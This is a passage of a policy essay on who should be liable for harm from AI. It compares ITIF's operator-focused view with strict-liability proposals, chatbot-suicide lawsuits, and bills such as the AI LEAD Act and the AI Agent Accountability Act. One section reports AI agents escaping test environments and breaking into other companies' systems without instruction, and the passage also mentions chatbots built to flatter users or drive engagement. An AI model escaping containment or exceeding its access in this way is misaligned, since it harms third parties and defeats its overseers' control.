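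Arnold recommended joint and several liability, under which a victim can recover the whole loss from any responsible party and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. The child's family could be paid without first working out whether the clinic or the developer was more to blame. Arnold also wanted Congress to limit contracts in which customers promise to cover a developer's legal costs. In theory, whom the law holds liable matters less if companies can bargain over who bears the risk, but a clinic that needs one of a handful of leading models has to accept the developer's terms.

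The Future of Life Institute makes a similar case in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). It says that developers routinely use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms, though it gives no examples. Its other main argument is that requiring a victim to prove negligence or a defect is "an impossible burden", because the company holds the records of how it designed, trained and tested the model. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, also find that secrecy about safety practices makes it hard to establish liability.

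Proving fault is not impossible, because plaintiffs can demand documents once a case gets past early dismissal, and a court can sometimes infer fault from the accident itself. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior gives the example of a driverless car that runs a red light. A tenfold overdose might be a similar case. Lior nonetheless thinks the leading developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that companies should bear a share when their choices in using a model contribute to the harm.

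The economic argument for strict liability is better than the one about evidence. To win a negligence case, a victim usually has to identify a precaution that the company should have taken. Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, points out that nobody yet knows how to make the most advanced systems reliably safe, so the precaution that would have prevented an accident may not have been invented. Suppose a new kind of test would cost a developer $2 million to create and would prevent $10 million of expected harm. If no other company uses such a test, a court is unlikely to call its absence negligent, so the developer saves $2 million by not creating it. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to pay $10 million for the harm if it didn't create the test, so it would create it.

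Castro's own account of liability's purpose relies on the same reasoning about costs. He applied it to operators and not developers, because operators make the most important decisions and developers can't foresee every use. Weil answers the point about foresight by arguing that a company will look harder for possible harms if it must pay for those it didn't foresee.

### The Institute's bill for catastrophes

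The Future of Life Institute would apply strict liability only to disasters. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), another model bill for the states, covers harm that kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, causes more than $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. The bill applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run. A developer could not defend itself by saying that the model acted autonomously. The bill would also void any contract that required a customer to cover the developer's liability under the act.

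One child's overdose would fall far below these thresholds. But deaths and injuries are added up over twelve months, so a dosing fault that killed 100 patients at different clinics in that time could make the developer liable. The bill would exempt the clinics, but their patients could still sue them for negligence, which would give the clinics more reason to check their dose tables.

### The effect on innovation and open models

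New and Castro feared that heavy regulation would reduce the use of AI and deprive people of some of its benefits. A clinic that dropped its chatbot might leave some patients with no advice at all. Lyons adds that special liability rules favour large companies, which can afford the audits, lawyers and insurance. He was criticising laws in Colorado and New York City that apply to businesses using AI to make decisions, so his point also counts against putting the main burden on operators such as the clinic, which is much smaller than the company that made its model.

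Weil considers the threat to innovation the best argument against strict liability, but thinks it fails. If a model does more good than harm, he says, building it should still be profitable after the developer pays for the harm. This assumes the developer collects most of the value. If doctors and patients keep most of the benefit while the developer pays for every injury, it may refuse to let clinics use a model that would have saved lives overall. Nobody seems to have measured how often this would happen.

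Open models are harder still, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can run or alter the model, and the developer can't monitor it or take it back. Arnold calls open release a major source of innovation, but notes that if lawmakers punish developers only when someone steals the weights, a developer can avoid the penalty by publishing them. Arnold suggests a safe harbour, or strict liability for the largest developers only. Weil accepts that stricter rules would discourage open release, but thinks this is justified for models that could do enormous damage. Under the Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill, a developer would be liable for reasonably foreseeable disasters for five years after release, even if others had modified the model.

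Castro's argument is strongest when the operator downloads the model, because the operator controls nearly everything that happens next. But such an operator is also the most likely to be untraceable or unable to pay.

Another weakness of strict liability, which Weil acknowledges, is that it does little to deter a disaster that would bankrupt a company many times over, because the company can lose no more than it owns. He therefore wants compulsory insurance, and extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have been catastrophes. But Anthropic warned investors in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The Institute's catastrophe bill doesn't require insurance. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the Yale Journal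 on Regulation, concludes that liability after the event is inadequate on its own and in some respects perverse, because society relies on developers to discover the risks. He wants government or neutral experts to check the developers' work beforehand.

The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI developers under current law if the courts consider AI socially useful. He thinks liability for negligence can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

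### Chatbots run by their own developers

The developers of the best-known consumer chatbots also operate them. OpenAI makes the models behind ChatGPT and runs the service, so it can't say that another business chose how to use them. In such cases, Castro's rule and the developer-based rules make the same company the defendant, and the remaining dispute is whether the plaintiff must prove negligence.

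Megan Garcia brought *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had used the company's Character.AI chatbot. The federal court in Florida treated the app as a product in deciding that the case could proceed, and it also allowed claims against Google as a supplier of the underlying technology. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) takes this as a sign that product liability can extend beyond the company whose name is on the app. Under ITIF's rule, Garcia would probably have had a claim against Character Technologies but not against Google, which is far better able to pay.

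No jury will decide the point in Garcia's case, because Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it and the cases of four other families, as Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court dismissed her suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

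Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, alleging that ChatGPT made him emotionally dependent on it and encouraged self-harm. The case is still pending. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) pleads strict product liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn. If the court accepts the strict liability claims, the Raines may not have to show that OpenAI was careless, although in practice the test for some design claims is close to negligence.

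Their case is now part of a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Early in 2026 a judge granted the original request for coordination, which covered twelve suits. By July there were about two dozen, and *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that the number could reach 50 or more and the litigation could last years. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents some of the plaintiffs, filed more suits in October and expects them to join the proceeding.

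### When a developer's own agents break into other systems

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems without direct human instruction. Anthropic soon reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, *AI Gone Rogue*, 2026). Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute also announced failures to contain AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

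ITIF's division between developers and operators fits these incidents poorly. If operating a system means deploying it for customers, a system in a test has no operator. If it means running the system, the developer is the operator. The second reading is more sensible, but then Castro's reason for sparing developers doesn't apply, because no other business had chosen a use that they couldn't foresee. The market incentive is also weak, because much of the damage falls on companies that never agreed to take part. By New and Castro's own account, existing legal frameworks may not be enough in such cases.

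Even if the developer were treated as the operator, the victim would still have to prove negligence. A company could argue that nobody could have foreseen the first escape. The Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* notes that this defence gets weaker with every new incident. More than one company may also be to blame. For example, Meta said that an outside firm testing its model had mistakenly given the model internet access.

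Product liability does not fit well when the developer has not yet sold the model. The federal computer-crime law requires intent, and no court has decided how to establish it when an AI system breaks in without a person directing it. The Institute's catastrophe bill would probably not apply to a breach that caused no disaster. Arnold's 2023 proposal fits better because it would make developers and operators strictly liable when a model acts on its own without human oversight. Arnold said at the time that no system had yet done this.

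The lawsuits so far may not settle who should compensate the victims. The chief executive of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into, has said he does not plan to sue. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), Iowa and seven other states sued OpenAI in October, mainly over misleading safety claims and children's data, and Iowa included a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents. In November, Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law, seeking a court order rather than damages.

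## How does ITIF's position bear on the liability bills in Congress and the states?

ITIF wants operators, which the bills usually call "deployers", to pay for harm from AI when they have been careless. Most of the main federal bills of 2025 and 2026 would let people sue developers, and at least two would do so even if the developer had taken all reasonable care. ITIF has criticised one proposal in detail, Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft. For most of the others, readers have to infer its view from what Castro told the Senate in 2023.

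| Proposal | What the person suing must prove | Who pays | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Careless design or warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a dangerous defect | The developer, and sometimes the deployer | Introduced in the Senate, September 2025 |
| Blackburn's draft (chatbot duty of care) | Lack of reasonable care against foreseeable harm | The chatbot's developer | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
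| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hacking by an agent, plus a different kind of fault for developers and operators | Either or both | Announced October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Harm from the developer's agent, but not carelessness | The developer | Discussion draft, October 2026 |

### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, S. 2937, would create a federal claim for harm caused by AI. Durbin and Hawley introduced it on September 29, 2025, and it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Injured people could sue individually or as a class, and state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could also sue.

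The bill sets out four claims against developers. Two are for negligence, one in designing the system and the other in giving instructions and warnings. The third is for breaking an express promise, as when a developer advertises a model as safe for medical advice and it isn't. The fourth is strict liability. If the system had a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse, the developer is liable even if it "exercised all possible care".

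A design defect may be hard to prove because the plaintiff normally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and for the most advanced models nobody may know of one. The bill drops this requirement when a design is "manifestly unreasonable", and it lets a court infer a defect when the accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. But the bill ties the requirement to the negligence claim and doesn't make clear whether it also applies to strict liability. If it doesn't, plaintiffs would have little reason to plead negligence.

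A deployer counts as a developer if it deliberately changes the system's purpose or function in a way the developer neither authorised nor could reasonably have expected, or if it intentionally misuses the system and the misuse causes the harm. A use the developer intended counts as neither such a change nor misuse. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer is liable in its place and can then try to recover the money.

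If the developer sells its model for building medical chatbots, the clinic whose chatbot recommends ten times the right dose for a child has used the model as intended. The judge must then dismiss the clinic from the case if it asks, as long as the developer is also a defendant and can pay. This nearly reverses ITIF's rule. It gives a better result when the developer knew that its model misplaced decimal points and told nobody, which is the case Castro's rule handles worst.

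The result is less clear if the clinic itself loaded a faulty dose table. The bill defines an AI system to include an "application", and a developer to include anyone who designs, produces or owns an AI system. A court might therefore treat the clinic as the developer of its own chatbot and hold it strictly liable. If not, the family could still sue the clinic for negligence under state law, which the bill overrides only where the two conflict.

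Companies that share the blame would also face some uncertainty, because the bill and its sponsors' summary differ. The summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, says a developer and a deployer may be jointly and severally liable if both contributed to the harm. That would normally let a family collect everything from either company, as Arnold recommended. But the bill limits each company's liability to the portion of the harm its own conduct caused. The bill does adopt something like Arnold's idea about contracts, since it would bar developers from enforcing terms that unreasonably limit their liability.

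Castro wanted to spare developers from liability because they can't foresee every use of a model. The bill partly reflects this view, since a developer would not be strictly liable for harm due solely to someone else's substantial modification. But its definition of a system's design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not avoid liability merely by showing that it hadn't expected the model's behavior. The bill would also cover harm that happened before it became law, if the lawsuit was filed afterward. That is hard to defend as deterrence, because a developer can't redesign a system it has already sold.

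The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* lists endorsers including child-safety groups and an AI company, Bria AI, but also the trial lawyers' association and organisations that represent plaintiffs, who would gain from more lawsuits. ITIF does not appear to have published a statement on the bill. Its principles imply that it would oppose strict liability and making the developer the main defendant. Its response to Blackburn suggests that it would find the two negligence claims no easier to accept, even though Castro accepts negligence as a test for operators.

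### Senator Blackburn's draft

Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, released the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act as a discussion draft on March 18, 2026. It would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. It would also ban minors from using AI companions, which are chatbots built to simulate a relationship, and require every chatbot to verify its users' ages. Chatbot developers would also have to take reasonable care, in how they design, build and run their products, against harm they could reasonably foresee.

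Johnson replied five days later in ITIF's *AI and Kids’ Safety Need Separate Solutions, Not New Problems* (2026). She argued that the duty of care is so vague and broad that developers would face "a minefield of litigation" and spend money on lawyers instead of safety features. On the repeal of Section 230, she repeated ITIF's argument that services would have to pay to fight even the suits they would win.

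Reasonable care is the ordinary test in negligence law, so the phrase alone can't be the problem. Johnson's objection is stronger when it concerns the kinds of harm involved. Courts have long experience with physical injuries such as an overdose, but much less with claims that a conversation worsened a teenager's eating disorder. A cautious company might make its chatbot refuse to discuss suicide or sexuality with anyone who could be a minor, including those who needed to talk. Collateral censorship is a more serious worry here than it was for Google's AI Overviews, because the user may have nowhere else to get help. Still, Congress could address this by specifying which harms the duty covers, and Johnson doesn't propose a narrower duty.

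ITIF also says it is "unclear" how Section 230 applies to AI-generated content. In 2023, it thought the law probably gave no protection and asked Congress to add some. Johnson does not repeat that request and says only that the uncertainty is no reason to throw out the existing law.

### What ITIF would do about chatbots and children

ITIF published its alternative in August, in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. Ambrose (2026) accepts that child suicides and other cases show "a clear need" for effective rules. Her main proposal is a "child flag" that parents could switch on once in a device's operating system. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for it and block children, but adults would not have to prove their age. She also wants better parental controls, more research and industry safety standards.

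Some of her proposals would bind companies. She supports the part of California's SB 243 that requires companies operating companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services and report each year how often they do so. She also thinks a chatbot offering a professional service should meet standards comparable to those for a human professional, and praises a Utah law under which a mental-health chatbot must pose no greater risk than a licensed therapist. That would also make a good liability test. It would treat the clinic's chatbot like a nurse on an advice line, whereas ITIF's Section 230 amendment might have made the clinic immune.

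Ambrose rejects duties of care for the same reasons as Johnson. The House passed the KIDS Act in June 2026, and by Ambrose's account it contains the Kids Online Safety Act, the best-known proposal for such a duty. She likes other parts of the KIDS Act, including an exemption for shopping chatbots.

Two of her arguments against regulation support holding developers liable. She says that warning labels don't protect children, who often don't understand them. If so, a warning should not be enough to meet a developer's responsibilities, and parents need to be able to sue over the design. She also opposes rules against sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users, and cites a study in *Science* that found people prefer sycophantic models even when the advice is bad. That preference explains why companies build these models but doesn't make them safe for a child. The Raines allege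 that their son became emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

The report focuses mostly on prevention and says little about who should compensate a family when prevention fails. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026) addresses that gap. It asks Congress to give developers and deployers a duty to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors, and to require them to test their chatbots for child safety and publish the results. Parents could use a breach of the duty in court. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* likewise presents such a duty as an extension of existing negligence and product liability law.

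Americans for Responsible Innovation doubts that voluntary standards will last. It says large AI companies have kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023, and it cites leaked documents that describe Meta training chatbots to message users first in order to "improve re-engagement and user retention". In October 2026, the nonprofit Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" after the chatbot failed to reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or professional. Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks a legal duty would probably have made OpenAI catch this before release. That is plausible but unproven, since a company can run the required tests and still miss a failure that appears only in long conversations.

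Character.AI filed for bankruptcy the same month. A right to sue does little for plaintiffs if the company can't pay, and the AI LEAD Act's rule about insolvent developers would help only if another company had deployed the chatbot. Testing before release matters more in such cases, and ITIF and its critics hold fairly close positions on it. Ambrose wants industry to agree on shared standards for emotional dependency and self-harm. Congress could make those standards binding, or give companies that passed an outside audit some protection from damages, much as ITIF proposed for social media in 2021.

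### The bills on AI agents

After AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, members of Congress began drafting bills to cover harm that no person had ordered. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the bill had already been introduced. It would amend the federal computer-crime law, which now requires prosecutors to prove intent.

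The Taiwanese reporter 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes separate liability tests for operators and developers. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it had not put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent was able to hack. Since the leading models can plainly hack, most cases against their developers would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable.

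Both tests depend on fault, which is consistent with ITIF's principles, but the bill is easier on operators than on developers. Developers could also face criminal penalties for what they merely should have known, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. New and Castro would reserve the most severe penalties for deliberate harm. Hawley spoke of "reckless" design when he first described his plan, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Recklessness would be a more defensible threshold for a crime, with ordinary carelessness left to civil suits.

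Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, according to Targeted News Service. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the draft would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The SAFE AI Act, another discussion draft, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

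Castro's rule weighs against both drafts. But as New and Castro admitted, the market gives a company little reason to prevent harm to outsiders. ITIF's own reasoning therefore supports strict liability better here than in the clinic's case, because the clinic chose its supplier.

### State bills and preemption

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a developer-liability bill that would have required the developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and let the state's attorney general sue them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models for their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. Castro makes much the same argument for focusing on operators.

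Newer state bills take opposite approaches. A New Jersey bill would treat chatbots as products, so plaintiffs there would no longer have to argue over whether product liability applies to software, though they would presumably still have to prove a defect. By ITIF's principles this goes too far, since it could make a developer liable for what an operator did with its model. Illinois's SB 3444 would instead limit developers' liability. That seems closer to Castro's position, but he wanted operators to answer for harm, and limiting developers' liability does not make operators liable. If the clinic had been careful and the developer had not, the family could recover nothing.

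ITIF wants Congress to stop states from passing their own AI laws. In ITIF's June statement *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI, Deepfakes, and Children's Safety* (2026), Johnson said Congress was wrong in 2025 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a spending bill. She was responding to reports that Blackburn was negotiating to trade preemption for bills on children's safety and digital replicas. Johnson wanted Congress to pass preemption on its own and leave existing laws to govern AI. Ambrose adds that nearly 100 state chatbot bills could create a patchwork of laws that would be hard to comply with and would not protect children.

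A ban on new state AI laws might protect developers less than it seems to. Negligence and product liability are mostly state law and much older than AI, so if existing laws stay in force, the Raines can keep suing OpenAI. Johnson calls those laws "flexible enough to govern AI effectively", but their central rule is the duty of reasonable care, which she had found too vague three months earlier. The ban could also block Illinois's limit on liability along with New Jersey's expansion of it.

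The federal drafts differ on how far preemption should go. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that in June, Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed overriding state laws on AI development for three years. Blackburn's draft is meant to create a single national rulebook, but Barnes & Thornburg warns that it may leave many general state laws in force. The AI LEAD Act would set a federal minimum and let states go further, which is the arrangement ITIF likes least.

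### The White House

The White House published a legislative framework two days after Blackburn's draft. It asked Congress to override state regulation of AI development and opposed state laws that would hold developers liable when other people use their models to break the law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Under that approach, if a fraudster uses a chatbot to write scam emails, victims could sue the fraudster but not the developer. ITIF's rule would also protect the developer in that case, and would generally do so when an operator was careless but broke no law.

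The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the framework's line is hard to draw for generative AI, because the design and the user's input together produce the result. It expects a narrow rule such as California's crisis-referral requirement to survive. A state requirement that companies keep adapting their safeguards to users' behaviour would be more open to challenge, since a developer could argue that the state was punishing it for what its users had done.

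By October, the administration was talking about developers differently. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety was best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to Stanciuc. Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law will work better than new rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that President Trump has said the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand.

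The two positions can be compatible if developers answer for what their models do unprompted and users answer for crimes they commit with them. ITIF shares the administration's preference for existing law, but Bessent would hold creators responsible, while Castro would first hold operators responsible. Existing law may not achieve what either wants. Stanciuc recounts that Weil told Bloomberg an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human and "no one could be liable under current law". The law professor Paul Ohm told Hawley's subcommittee that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's powers over unfair practices could fill part of the gap, but he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, according to Roll Call.
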